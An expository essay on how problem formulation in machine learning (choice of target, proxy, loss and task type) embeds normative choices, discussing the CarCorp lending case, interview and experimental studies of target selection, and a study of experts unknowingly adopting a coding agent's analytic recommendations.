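# How Problem Formulation in Machine Learning Encodes Normative Choices

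## What a problem formulation is and how it can carry value judgements

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that reads handwritten postal codes, a developer collects images of digits, labels each with the right answer, and runs a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose program until its answers mostly match the labels. Before she can start, someone has to decide what inputs the program will receive, what outputs it will return, and how to measure its errors. Problem formulation is the process of making these decisions, which turn a practical goal into a defined learning problem.

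Most goals need a longer translation than postal codes do. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) take the case of an employer who wants to hire "good" salespeople. No database records this directly, and the employer may care about qualities, such as being personable, that are hard to measure. Sales figures are easy to monitor, so the employer defines a good employee as one with high predicted sales, and the hiring problem becomes one of predicting sales. Even if the program predicts sales very well, whether it finds good employees depends on that definition, which was set before any training. Some researchers hold that steps like this one carry judgements about what matters, while others regard them as ordinary engineering.

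### The parts of a supervised problem

In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, a program receives an input about a case, such as an image or a patient's record, and returns an answer, called the output. The training data give each input a label, which is the answer recorded as correct. Training is the search for a program whose outputs agree with the labels, and the loss is a function that measures each disagreement as a number.

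Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gives the formal version. Inputs x come from a source with a fixed but unknown distribution. A "supervisor" returns an answer y for each x, again by a fixed but unknown rule, which may involve chance. The learning machine has a set of functions f to choose from, and a loss L(y, f(x)) measures the discrepancy between the supervisor's answer and the machine's. The goal is the function with the least expected loss, or risk:

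R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]

The expectation runs over all the cases that the source could produce. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution, so training minimises the average loss over the n examples at hand:

(1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Writing down a supervised problem means choosing a set of possible inputs X, a set of possible outputs Y, a source of examples and a loss. In Vapnik's own application, X contains images of digits from a US postal database, Y contains the ten digits, the source supplies 9,709 training examples, and an error is a misread digit. A standard neural network misread 5.1% of the test digits, the best method 3.3%, and people about 2.5%. These percentages are meaningful only because the four choices have already been made. Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, make the general point that once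 an analyst has fixed the form of the model and the criterion for evaluating it, only an optimisation task remains.

The available data can rule out some options for the four choices. The car-finance firm that Passi and Barocas studied, for example, had too few records to use the target it first wanted. But when the data permit several formulations, they do not determine which one to use.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) gives the example of a child-welfare hotline. For each referred child, the hotline's records hold some features X, whether staff investigated (T = 1) or screened the call out (T = 0), and an outcome Y, such as a later re-referral. An analyst can use these records to estimate E[Y | X], the expected outcome for children with these features given how staff have treated such children in the past. From these same records, she can also estimate E[Y(0)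 | X], the expected outcome if staff screened the call out, by training only on children whose calls staff did screen out. This second estimate assumes, roughly, that the recorded features cover whatever influenced both the screening decision and the outcome, and that staff screened out some children of every kind. The two estimates differ wherever investigation helped. A child whom services protected looks low-risk by E[Y | X] but may be high-risk by E[Y(0) | X]. A call screener needs E[Y(0) | X], while a manager forecasting next year's re-referrals under unchanged practice needs E[Y | X].

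The loss function can also carry a value judgement. An exercise in the textbook *The Statistical Compass* (2026) compares misclassification loss with a loss that penalizes a missed case five times as heavily as a false alarm. If a patient has probability p of disease, leaving the patient alone has an expected loss of 5p and raising the alarm has an expected loss of 1 − p, so raising the alarm is better whenever p exceeds 1/6. With equal penalties, the threshold is 1/2. A clinic using the five-to-one loss would therefore call back a patient with a 30% risk whom a clinic using equal penalties would send home on the same evidence.

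Comparing the accuracy of several formulations does not settle which one to use. Accuracy is itself a loss, and when the targets differ, error rates show only which target is easier to predict. Learning theory does not settle the choice either, because, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) points out, its guarantees hold relative to choices that someone has already made.

### Task, output and training signal

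*AI Thinking* (Newman-Griffis, 2024), a framework for people who apply AI in their own fields, breaks formulation into three elements that are closer to the decisions most teams face than the abstract X, Y and L. The task is the kind of question, such as image classification, text generation or speech recognition. The output is the form of the answer, such as one category, several numeric scores or a stretch of text. The training signal covers both whatever marks a result as desired or undesired and the measure that penalises errors. In Vapnik's terms, the output fixes Y, and the training signal combines the supervisor and the loss. The task has no symbol of its own and is more like a template that allows some methods and rules out others. Newman-Griffis calls formulation "highly epistemically loaded" because it involves normative decisions about what matters and about which statements a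 system can meaningfully make.

In his hypothetical example, a large health system with a mostly rural population wants help deciding who should receive a donated organ. Its informaticians simulate each patient's overall health after a transplant and return a single score. They train one deep neural network on the system's own records and those of a big urban system elsewhere, and judge it by how faithfully it reproduces past transplant decisions. An audit a year later finds that the tool recommends urban patients at a higher rate than rural ones, and that racial disparities in health outcomes are wider among rural patients. Patients who are not chosen learn little about why.

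The redesign first narrows the AI system's task to assessing a patient's health status, because clinicians already combine health status with other standard variables, and explicit rules can handle those. The system now predicts several component outcomes, as categories or numbers, and a visible, adjustable formula combines them.

Suppose such a formula has two components, early survival and long-term health, each scored from 0 to 1. Patient A scores 0.9 and 0.4, and patient B scores 0.7 and 0.7. If early survival has weight w and long-term health has weight 1 − w, A's total is 0.4 + 0.5w and B's is 0.7. A goes first when w is above 0.6, and B goes first when it is below. Medical facts about A and B don't determine w. A single-score system also ranks A and B, so it makes a trade-off too, but a clinician can't look up or change that trade-off.

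The case is only an illustration, because Newman-Griffis wrote both endings. Even within the story, one cannot credit the better result to the output format, since the redesign also changes the models, the data and the people the team consults. The new system also still learns from a final ranking of patients, and Newman-Griffis does not explain what makes that ranking right.

### Constructs, proxies and kinds of bias

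A construct is something one wants to know about but cannot observe directly, such as health status, employee quality, or crime. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a construct. For example, sales figures can stand in for employee quality, and one widely deployed health algorithm used spending on care as a proxy for health need. The target variable, which is the recorded quantity that a predictive model learns to predict, is very often a proxy.

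A normative choice depends on a judgement about what matters or what ought to be done, and not on facts alone. Setting the weight w is a clear example. Choosing a proxy usually involves both factual and normative judgements. Passi and Barocas note that arrests are a racially skewed record of crime. This is a factual objection to using arrests as a proxy, and anyone can check it whatever their values.

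Epistemic bias, finally, is a systematic limit or tilt in what a system can represent, assert or treat as correct that comes from the formulation. It is easy to confuse with other things called bias. If rural patients seldom appear in the transplant records, the data are unrepresentative and better records would help, but even with perfect records a single score would still hide the trade-off between early survival and long-term health. Statistical bias is the difference between the average value of an estimate, over repeated samples, and the quantity it estimates. An estimate of E[Y | X] can have no statistical bias and still be useless to a call screener who needs E[Y(0) | X]. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning algorithm to prefer some functions over others on the same examples; *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) represents it by the set of functions that the learner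 may choose from. It concerns how the learner gets from examples to a function, whereas epistemic bias as defined here can already be present in what the examples represent. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021), however, uses "epistemic biases" for tendencies that affect how well a learner generalises, which is much closer to inductive bias.

### Whether the choices are value judgements

Researchers have long known that problem formulation is hard. Marvin Minsky published a paper called "Problems of formulation for artificial intelligence" in 1962, and Newman-Griffis cites it as a sign that describing problems well was a core part of the field from its earliest days. Knowledge discovery in databases, a field named after a 1989 workshop, covered the whole process of getting from a question to a usable result. Fayyad and colleagues divided that process into nine steps, the fifth of which was matching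 goals to methods such as classification or regression, and observed that much of the effort in applications can go into "asking the right question". CRISP-DM, an industry standard developed by DaimlerChrysler, SPSS and NCR, followed in 2000. Its guide, *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), turns the business goal of higher catalogue sales into a prediction of how many widgets a customer will buy, and warns of producing "the right answers to the wrong questions". Passi and Barocas complain that the guide hardly explains how to make this conversion. These texts treat a bad formulation mainly as a waste of effort. More recent writers also treat it as an ethical matter, among them Amironesei, Denton and Hanna (2021), who describe formulation as an interpretive practice in *Notes on Problem Formulation in Machine Learning*.

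Someone who calls formulations value-laden may mean any of three things, in rising order of strength:

1. Different formulations of the same goal have unequal consequences for the people they affect.
2. Choosing among formulations requires value judgements.
3. No neutral formulation exists.

The claim about unequal consequences is the easiest to support. Passi and Barocas describe three ways the choice of target can lead to unequal treatment of groups. The quality the employer picks may be unevenly distributed among the groups, the records may measure it less accurately for some groups, or it may be harder to predict for some. Inaccurate records are especially troublesome because test data usually contain the same errors as the training data, so the performance figures look fine.

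Unequal consequences alone do not show that choosing a target requires a value judgement. If one target served the employer just as well as another and also excluded fewer qualified applicants, there would be little to weigh up. The argument for value judgements needs cases that involve trade-offs. Philosophers of science describe one such case, called inductive risk, in which the evidence is uncertain and how much of it is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as with the five-to-one loss. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adds that builders also choose among cognitive values, such as parsimony and predictive power, and have to specify what each of these means. This broadens the claim but also weakens it, because one can grant that a preference for economical models is a value of a sort without conceding anything about morals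 or politics.

*Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) gives the most careful argument that no neutral formulation exists. It counts a system as neutral only if values other than the system's own aim play no role in how it delivers results. A search engine aims at relevance, which has several dimensions. For the query "hurricane", a detailed page on how hurricanes form does better on some of them, and a brief page on Hurricane Katrina does better on others. The idea of relevance does not determine how to weight these dimensions, so some other value has to. Phillips-Brown grants that the searcher's purpose sometimes settles the weighting, but gives the example of a child who is simply curious about hurricanes and whose purpose leaves it open.

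The transplant weights have the same structure, and the argument looks sound wherever an aim has several dimensions and no privileged way to trade them off. Phillips-Brown limits the conclusion to search engines and most other algorithmic systems with growing power over people's lives, and reading digits may well be an exception. "Neutral" can also describe how a decision is justified. *Lecture I* (2024), on government by algorithm, sets aside neutrality of outcome as unattainable and keeps neutrality of justification, which requires decisions to rest on things people can broadly agree on. A formulation with unequal effects might still meet that standard.

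An opposing view is that formulation is technical work, and that values enter only through the goal a client sets and the use people make of the result. The crude version holds that data-driven models are free of theory and therefore of human judgement. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rejects this because people's values shape the selection of datasets and variables. The better version accepts that formulation involves plenty of judgement, but takes it to be expertise about how to reach the goal. In this spirit, *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025) describes the loss as usually a balance between the problem at hand and the computation needed to minimise it. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) treats a human's choice of loss as a problem of designing incentives for the machine, which has better and worse answers once the human's preferences are given. This outlook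 resembles the value-free ideal in science, which is that scientists should keep contextual values out of their reasoning as far as they can. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces that ideal to Max Weber and judges it unattainable.

Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write predictive code in settings where past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes, and checked whether the code estimated risk without intervention. With no hint in the prompt, none of the six older models did so in the child-welfare and healthcare settings, and the five newer ones did so in 23% and 2% of their responses, respectively. (Results were better in an employment setting.) When the prompt stated the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate rose to 99–100%. This gives the technical view some support, because it shows that a fully stated goal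 can have a right formulation, but someone still had to choose the target before the prompt could state it.

College admissions raise the same difficulty. Some US universities predict how large a discount would sway each applicant. A university can then split one needy student's $20,000 scholarship among four wealthier students who will pay the rest of their tuition, and gain $240,000 over four years. One critic whom Passi and Barocas discuss blames the objective, arguing that the results would have been different if the university had looked for the most diverse class that would reach a given graduation rate. That diagnosis fits the technical view, but the view is harder to apply when nobody has such a precise objective. Passi and Barocas think this is usually the case, since goals are rarely well defined at the start and change as a team looks for something it can predict.

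A defender can answer that such refinements are part of setting the goal, and that the engineer should hand them back to the client. Formal work may help with this, since it can make a project's beliefs, values and goals explicit, as Barocas (2019) remarks in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*. The two sides then disagree partly over what to call the goal and what to call the formulation. There is also a factual question of whether the goal, as the people entitled to set it actually state it, leaves one acceptable formulation or several, and the answer may differ between projects.

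## How a goal is turned into a learning problem in practice

Guides such as CRISP-DM treat translating a business goal into a learning problem mainly as a step that managers and analysts complete before modelling starts. Researchers who have watched or interviewed data scientists describe a longer process, in which the problem keeps changing as the team learns what its data can support.

Passi and Barocas give the most detailed account. In 2017, one of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector, and collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. The project they describe belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp.

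### The car-finance project

CarCorp collects the details of people who want a car loan but have low credit scores or little credit history. It sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

The staff had different ideas about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they narrowed this down to whether the person could get financing. That depended on the dealer, because dealers approve loans in different ways. A good lead for a given dealer was therefore someone that dealer would finance, and the learning problem was to match each person with the dealers most likely to finance them.

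CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but it seldom learned what happened to them because dealers had little reason to share their approval decisions, and few did. The data scientists advised the business team to start collecting those decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict from the records they already had.

They settled on credit scores. US law bars CarCorp from getting a person's exact score from a credit bureau unless the person consents, and people have no reason to consent for a company that does not lend. However, some of CarCorp's partners supplied score ranges, such as 476–525, for about 10% of the leads. These ranges improved the company's predictions of who would get a loan, so the business team asked whether machine learning could fill in the ranges for the other 90%.

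The partners used different, overlapping ranges. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts offered a shortcut. Market research and industry word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The exact ranges no longer mattered, and the problem became classifying people as above or below 500.

Many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the threshold. The best models separated these people only slightly better than chance. Free tax data by postal code did not help. Experian, a credit bureau, sold richer data, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would help without buying it, and the team decided not to. Two months later, with no progress, the company halted the project.

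By then a credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for a person's ability to get financing, which stood in for the quality of a lead. Each substitution was sensible given the one before. A business analyst later explained the failure by saying that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, most of which no database captures, so low scores are hard to tell apart. That explains why the team could not predict credit scores, but the original goal of sending dealers better leads does not require predicting them. Passi and Barocas take his remark as a sign that the latest formulation had changed how the staff understood the goal.

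The business side, not the data scientists, proposed the project's threshold of 500, because it made a data-cleaning job easier. This also complicates the view that values enter through the client's goal while engineers handle the rest, since on that view the business side is the client. Other people narrowed the options without attending a meeting: dealers did not share their decisions, partners reported ranges, and legislators restricted access to credit files. The account mentions nobody who spoke for the borrowers.

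### Whether matching or classification was fairer

The matching version would send each person's details to the dealer most likely to finance them, based on that dealer's past decisions. Almost everyone would have some chance of reaching a dealer, although a minimum probability would exclude some people. The classification version would drop everyone with a predicted score below 500, including people some dealers would have financed.

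Suppose Ana has a score of 480, and one local dealer often lends to people like her. Ben has a score of 520 but lives in a neighbourhood whose residents dealers have usually turned down. Matching learns from the dealers' past choices, so it sends Ana to the dealer who is likely to accept her and may not send Ben to any dealer. Classification excludes Ana and sends Ben to dealers who might not otherwise have considered him.

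Passi and Barocas say that matching looks better if the priority is to give people as many chances of a loan as possible. Classification may look better for counteracting dealers' existing biases, because it could lead dealers to consider people unlike those they have financed before. They think it is far from obvious which concern is more serious.

Part of this disagreement is factual. Classification counteracts dealers' biases only if credit scores are less biased than the dealers' decisions, and only if dealers then lend to the new people they hear about. Passi and Barocas raise this benefit as a possibility but do not test it, and because the project stopped, neither version affected a borrower. Even if both conditions held, someone would still have to decide how to weigh Ana's lost loan against Ben's new one, because that can't be determined from the lending records.

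Nobody at CarCorp discussed the choice in these terms. Passi and Barocas found that business needs, the available data, the type of algorithm and the price of extra data shaped the formulation far more than anyone's ethical commitments did.

In their notes on problem formulation, Amironesei, Denton and Hanna discuss a case in which LinkedIn, the professional networking site, replaced a single measure of engagement with several competing measures for its emails to members. To illustrate such a change with invented numbers, suppose that for every 1,000 members, daily emails produce 300 visits to the site and 20 cancelled subscriptions, while weekly emails produce 200 visits and 5 cancellations. If the company counts only visits, daily emails score higher. It could also count each cancellation as a loss equal to k visits, but it would have to choose k itself, because the email logs don't contain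 it. Daily emails would then score 300 − 20k and weekly emails 200 − 5k, so weekly emails would score higher whenever k is above about 6.7.

Amironesei, Denton and Hanna argue against treating machine learning problems as given. A defender of the technical view could reply that a company in this position cared about annoyed members all along and left them out of its first measure by mistake, so the revision corrects an error and changes no values. This may well be right about adding the second measure. It is less convincing about the weight k, since a company can dislike cancellations without having any view on how many visits each one is worth.

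### What data scientists trade off

CarCorp was one project and may have been unusually awkward, but *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found much the same way of working among 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project and then chose a target for an imaginary one. The textbook order is to define a construct, design a test for it and then collect the data. These data scientists usually started with existing data, often collected for another purpose, and worked out what it could stand for. The title borrows the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making things out of whatever is at hand.

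The interviewees judged a possible target by five criteria:

- validity, which is how well the target captures the construct
- predictive performance, which is how accurately a model can predict the target
- simplicity, which includes how easily the team can explain and maintain the formulation
- resource requirements, such as the cost of getting more data
- portability, which is how easily the definition carries over to another clinic or school district

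When a target failed on one of these, they reworked it, sometimes by swapping it for another, as CarCorp did. A researcher predicting complications of diabetes began with a cardiovascular outcome, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function. The new target was closely related to some of the model's inputs, so it was unclear whether the model had learned anything worth knowing. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic.

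Another way was to combine several records into one target. An interviewee who wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students used test scores to predict each student's grades and treated the gap between actual and predicted grades as work ethic. A student who earns a grade average of 2.9 when test scores predict 3.4 gets −0.5, which counts as a poor work ethic. The interviewee had some evidence for this reading, because students with low values were more willing than others to copy homework, and the predictions correlated with who stayed on and graduated. But a student who works nights or falls ill could also earn lower grades than expected and leave early, so the link with graduation is weaker evidence than it looks.

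Data scientists also borrowed formulations from earlier projects. A team building an automatic essay grader with a six-point scale adopted the field's usual measure of agreement with human graders, and found that the model almost never gave a six. The measure penalises an error by the square of its size, which favours less extreme grades. If an essay has a 50% chance of deserving a six, a 30% chance of a five and a 20% chance of a four, a grade of six has an expected penalty of 1.1 and a grade of five only 0.7, even though six is the most likely grade. Some students rewrote their essays dozens of times trying to get a perfect score. The team changed to a measure that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of getting a six.

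Some compromises involved considerations other than accuracy or money. One interviewee, a data scientist working on software for teaching mathematics, had reading-test scores from only a few schools. The interviewee could have asked for more testing but objected that tests take time out of a crowded school calendar, which was an explicit judgement about how children's time should be used. The team used pupils' performance on an early lesson as a substitute and checked it against the test scores it had.

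Guerdan and colleagues noticed that the interviewees were stricter about predictive performance than about validity. Several had fixed cut-offs for performance. One required an AUC of at least 0.7, meaning that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one at least 70% of the time. Nobody had a comparable cut-off for validity, and interviewees tolerated flaws in it, especially when the stakes seemed low. Guerdan and colleagues attribute this to performance being a single number, while judging validity requires combining several kinds of evidence. If they are right, people will tend to sacrifice validity when the two conflict.

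Good performance can also hide a flaw. One interviewee built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results accurately. But only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results, whereas the clinic would use the model on everyone. The accuracy figures did not reveal this problem, so someone had to find it by thinking about where the records came from. The team found no way around it and gave up the project.

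Guerdan and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their own professional networks and relied mostly on the interviewees' memories, so the study cannot show how common any of these habits is. It does make it less likely that CarCorp was an isolated case.

### The pull of easy targets

If data scientists insist on performance but compromise on validity, faster tools could make matters worse by producing performance figures for more and more candidate targets. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested this with 48 students who had all taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. The participants imagined that they worked for a university during the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy, and the other was to find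 students whose academic work was suffering and offer them tutoring.

For each task, participants had ten yes-or-no survey items and could use one as the target or join two with "or", which gives 55 possible targets. The mental health items ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent hand washing and online grocery shopping. Whenever a participant tried a target, the software trained a model and displayed its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it correctly identifies. A model could have high sensitivity for online grocery shopping and still be no use for finding people who need therapy.

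Guo and colleagues compared four versions of the software. The baseline made no recommendations. Relevance First ranked candidates by how similar in meaning their descriptions were to the goal's, as measured by a language model. Performance First ranked them by sensitivity, highest first. Pareto Front started with the candidates that no other candidate beat on both relevance and sensitivity. Each participant used two of the four versions, so 24 people used each one.

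With the baseline and Performance First versions, participants chose targets that were easier to predict and less relevant. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two group averages in standard deviations; 0.8 is usually considered large. A positive number means the version named first scored higher, and a dash means Guo and colleagues report no effect size.

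| Comparison | Relevance, by text similarity | Relevance, by participants' judgements | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance First vs baseline | 1.14 | – | – |
| Pareto Front vs baseline | 1.16 | 0.75 | −0.84 |
| Relevance First vs Performance First | 1.33 | 0.78 | −0.84 |
| Pareto Front vs Performance First | 1.34 | 0.84 | −1.13 |

The first column of results probably overstates the benefit of the relevance score. Guo and colleagues showed participants that score in Relevance First and Pareto Front, then graded their choices with it, so participants could do well just by following it. The next column avoids this problem by grading choices against a ranking built from participants' own comparisons of pairs of targets. The gaps shrink but remain sizeable, although the one between Pareto Front and the baseline narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.066). The evidence that performance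 rankings lead people to choose less relevant targets is therefore stronger than the evidence that people do so without guidance.

Participants' viewing records suggest some drift without recommendations. Baseline users tended to start with highly relevant targets and move towards ones with higher sensitivity. They seem not to have noticed this shift, since participants in every condition rated their final choice as "moderately relevant" on average. Showing a relevance score did not slow people down. Pareto Front users averaged 286 seconds and baseline users 402, though this difference was also not statistically significant.

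Moving to an easier target can be the right decision. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians would like a warning twelve hours ahead, but if a model is reliable only three hours ahead, the shorter warning may help more patients. The researchers also deliberately picked items for which relevance and sensitivity conflicted, and for the tutoring task they created the conflict by attaching new item names to the mental health data. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to the conflict but can't show how often it occurs. The participants were students, and Guo and colleagues accept that experts with a clearer idea of the goal might be less drawn to an easier target.

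### AI agents as formulators

Analysts now hand much of this work to AI agents, which write and run the code and suggest next steps. Zhang and Coston found in a test that language models often estimate the wrong target unless the prompt spells out the right one. They see a further risk in how readily people accept an agent's suggestions. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

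*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), the Anthropic study behind that article, tested the assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference an action makes. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how an advisory programme affected farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended either expanding or ending the programme.

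In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), analysts evaluating a programme had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure the outcome as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. This choice can determine whether the programme counts as a success. If it raises yield per hectare by 10% and costs per hectare by 15%, yield per unit of cost falls by about 4%.

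*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) reports on a study in which a coin flip determined which option an agent would favour for each decision, without the participants knowing. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

Participants went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report a rate of 92% for the choice of outcome measure, the decision most similar to choosing a target variable. Participants who had already taken a position were also much more likely to change it when the agent favored the opposite one.

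The agent's lean on the final recommendation, also set by a coin flip, had no statistically clear effect. Its leans on the earlier decisions may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the leans alone, against 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The study had only 50 participants, so the 82% might not hold up in a larger sample. Still, it is what one would expect if people resist influence on the conclusion more than on the choices that lead to it.

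Afterwards, most participants could accurately say what they had decided, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent, so someone reading their reports would have been unlikely to notice its influence.

Following the agent was not a mistake in any single case, because both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly. The cooperative was fictional, so participants could not ask it whether land or money was scarcer, and people who know their client might push back more. KIberblick also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters less for the 86% than it would for a marginal result, since the effect is very large. A more worrying possibility outside the experiment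 is that a widely used agent with a settled preference would push all analysts the same way, whereas a coin flip pushes them in different directions.

It is unclear how settled such preferences are, because AI analysts also disagree with one another. Zhang and Coston describe research in which autonomous AI analysts produced divergent estimates and conclusions even though they received the same data, hypothesis and precisely defined quantity to estimate. Changing the underlying model or the persona in the prompt shifted the conclusions, even among analyses that passed a methodological audit.

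Agents have more discretion when they also choose the target. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports an experiment in which each agent started with one of two opposing beliefs about a scientific question and then fitted 100 versions of the analysis, which could differ in the outcome variable, the sample, the statistical method and four other respects. A person who asks one agent for one analysis sees only one of the many possible versions. Running several agents with different starting beliefs would at least show whether the conclusion depends on choices that nobody has discussed.

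### Whether a convenient choice is a normative one

Most of the choices described so far had practical motives. CarCorp's analysts picked 500 because it simplified a messy dataset, and the diabetes researcher changed targets because the first was hard to predict. Calling these decisions normative mostly makes sense, even though nobody was thinking about values, if we distinguish between what people intended, what their choices did, and what it would take to justify those choices.

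Intention matters for blame, and sometimes for the law. Passi and Barocas draw on the American legal distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. An employer who picks a target because it tracks race is guilty of disparate treatment, though this may be hard to prove when the target looks neutral. Another employer could arrive at the same model for ordinary business reasons and reject the same applicants, which may still cause a disparate impact.

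Whether a choice is normative depends on the defence it would need, not on its effects alone. Even someone who knew all the relevant facts would have to justify how Ana and Ben are treated in order to defend the threshold of 500 against the matching version. The CarCorp analysts' choice needed that defence, even though they never had to give it.

Convenience can be a good reason for choosing a target. Money and time spent on a better target cannot be used for other things, and the data scientist who refused to give children more tests was right to take that into account. But convenience justifies a choice only if the savings are worth what the choice gives up. The interviewees who accepted weaker validity when the stakes were low were already making this comparison informally.

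Even when the data leave only one workable formulation, someone still decides whether it is good enough to use. CarCorp could not have built the matching version with the records it had, and it makes little sense to criticise the company for that. But it could have waited for dealers' decisions to accumulate, paid for them, or dropped the project earlier, as the coeliac team did when it found no sound target.

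The agent experiment is the clearest case of a choice made without intention. A coin flip decided whether a farming cooperative should care more about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. Most participants adopted the result, many without noticing that anything had steered them. But the right choice depends on what the cooperative's members want from their land and money, so someone who knew them needed to make it.

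## Choosing the task type: classification, ranking, sequence labelling or generation

When CarCorp's analysts gave up matching borrowers with dealers and began sorting borrowers by whether their credit scores were above or below 500, they changed the task type as well as the target. Four task types are especially common. Classification puts each case in a category, ranking puts cases in order, sequence labelling marks parts of a text or other sequence, and generation produces new content.

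A hypothetical benefits office illustrates how much the choice of task type matters. The office receives 1,000 applications for a disability benefit, each with a file of medical records, and has enough staff to review 200 of them in full. Applicants qualify if their disability meets a severity standard set out in the rules. The office wants software to help it use the 200 reviews well. The example assumes at first that the software makes no mistakes, so any problem comes from the task type alone.

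### Classes and positions

A classifier is a function from cases to a fixed list of classes, f: X → {1, …, K}. A disability benefits office would have two classes, "qualifies" and "does not qualify". The function takes one application at a time, so an applicant's class does not depend on who else applied. This assumes that someone has settled the classes in advance and that each case can be judged on its own. Classification suits entitlements, where everyone who meets the standard should get the same answer. It cannot express degrees within a class, so someone who barely meets the standard gets the same label as someone who cannot get out of bed.

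A ranker orders a set of cases, usually by computing a score s(x) for each one and sorting by it. Only the order matters, so three applicants with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 get the same ranking as three with 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, even if the first three all qualify and the others do not. Someone also comes last even when everyone qualifies. Ranking assumes that all the cases can be compared on one scale. It is the natural choice when the number of places is truly fixed, as with donated organs, or when a reader will look at only the first few items.

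If 300 of the 1,000 applicants qualify, a perfect ranker puts them in the first 300 positions. Staff review only the first 200, so 100 qualified applicants never get a review. If only 100 qualify, the first 200 positions contain all of them plus 100 people who don't qualify. In both cases, the office has only a numbered list of 1,000 names before the reviews start. If a review shows that the 200th applicant qualifies, staff can guess that others further down do too, but they can't tell how many.

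A perfect classifier would flag 300 applications in the first year and 100 in the second, so the office would know at once whether its budget of 200 reviews was too small or too large. In the first year, it would need another way to pick 200 applications, such as a lottery or the date of application, because the labels treat all 300 people alike. In the second, it would have to decide what to do with the spare reviews. Still, a manager who sees 300 flags can ask for money for 100 more reviews, while a ranking alone provides no figure to put in the request. With only a ranking, applicants who miss out on a review because of a staff shortage appear to have missed out because they ranked too low.

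Unlike a ranking alone, a classifier gives a count of the people who qualify, and mistakes make that count less accurate but not useless. Suppose that, among 1,000 applicants, the classifier flags 90% of those who qualify and 10% of those who don't. When 300 people qualify, it flags 270 + 70 = 340. When 100 qualify, it flags 90 + 90 = 180. If the office knows the two rates from past reviews, it can recover the true number by subtracting 100 (10% of all applicants) from the number flagged and dividing the result by 0.8 (the difference between the rates).

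### Two ways to code physical activity

Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier (2021), in *Automated Coding of Under-Studied Medical Concept Domains*, used real clinical notes to compare classification with a method closely related to ranking. They wanted software to read a therapist's remark, such as "Pt ambulated 300ft", and assign the matching code (here, the one for walking) from the World Health Organization's classification of functioning and disability. Their data consisted of 4,527 reports of activity from 400 physical therapy records at the US National Institutes of Health. Annotators had assigned each report one of 12 codes or, for the 161 that fitted none, "Other".

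Their classifiers learned from examples to choose among the 13 labels and had no information about what the codes mean. The alternative, candidate selection, compares a report with the official definition of each code, in effect ranks the codes by similarity, and returns the top one.

In the simplest version, similarity depends on shared words. Removing common words leaves four words in "Pt gets to work on foot" and five in a shortened definition of walking. They share only "foot", so their cosine similarity, a standard measure of overlap, is 1/(√4 × √5), or about 0.22. A more elaborate version represents words as vectors, lists of numbers that tend to be similar for words with similar uses. It also trains a neural network to adjust each definition to the report at hand.

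Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier scored the systems by macro-averaged F-1. The F-1 score for a code combines how often the system is right when it assigns that code with the share of the code's true cases it finds. Macro-averaging gives every code equal weight, however rare. The best system scored 84.0 out of 100, compared with 29.5 for matching on shared words and at most 23.6 for comparing vectors without the trained network.

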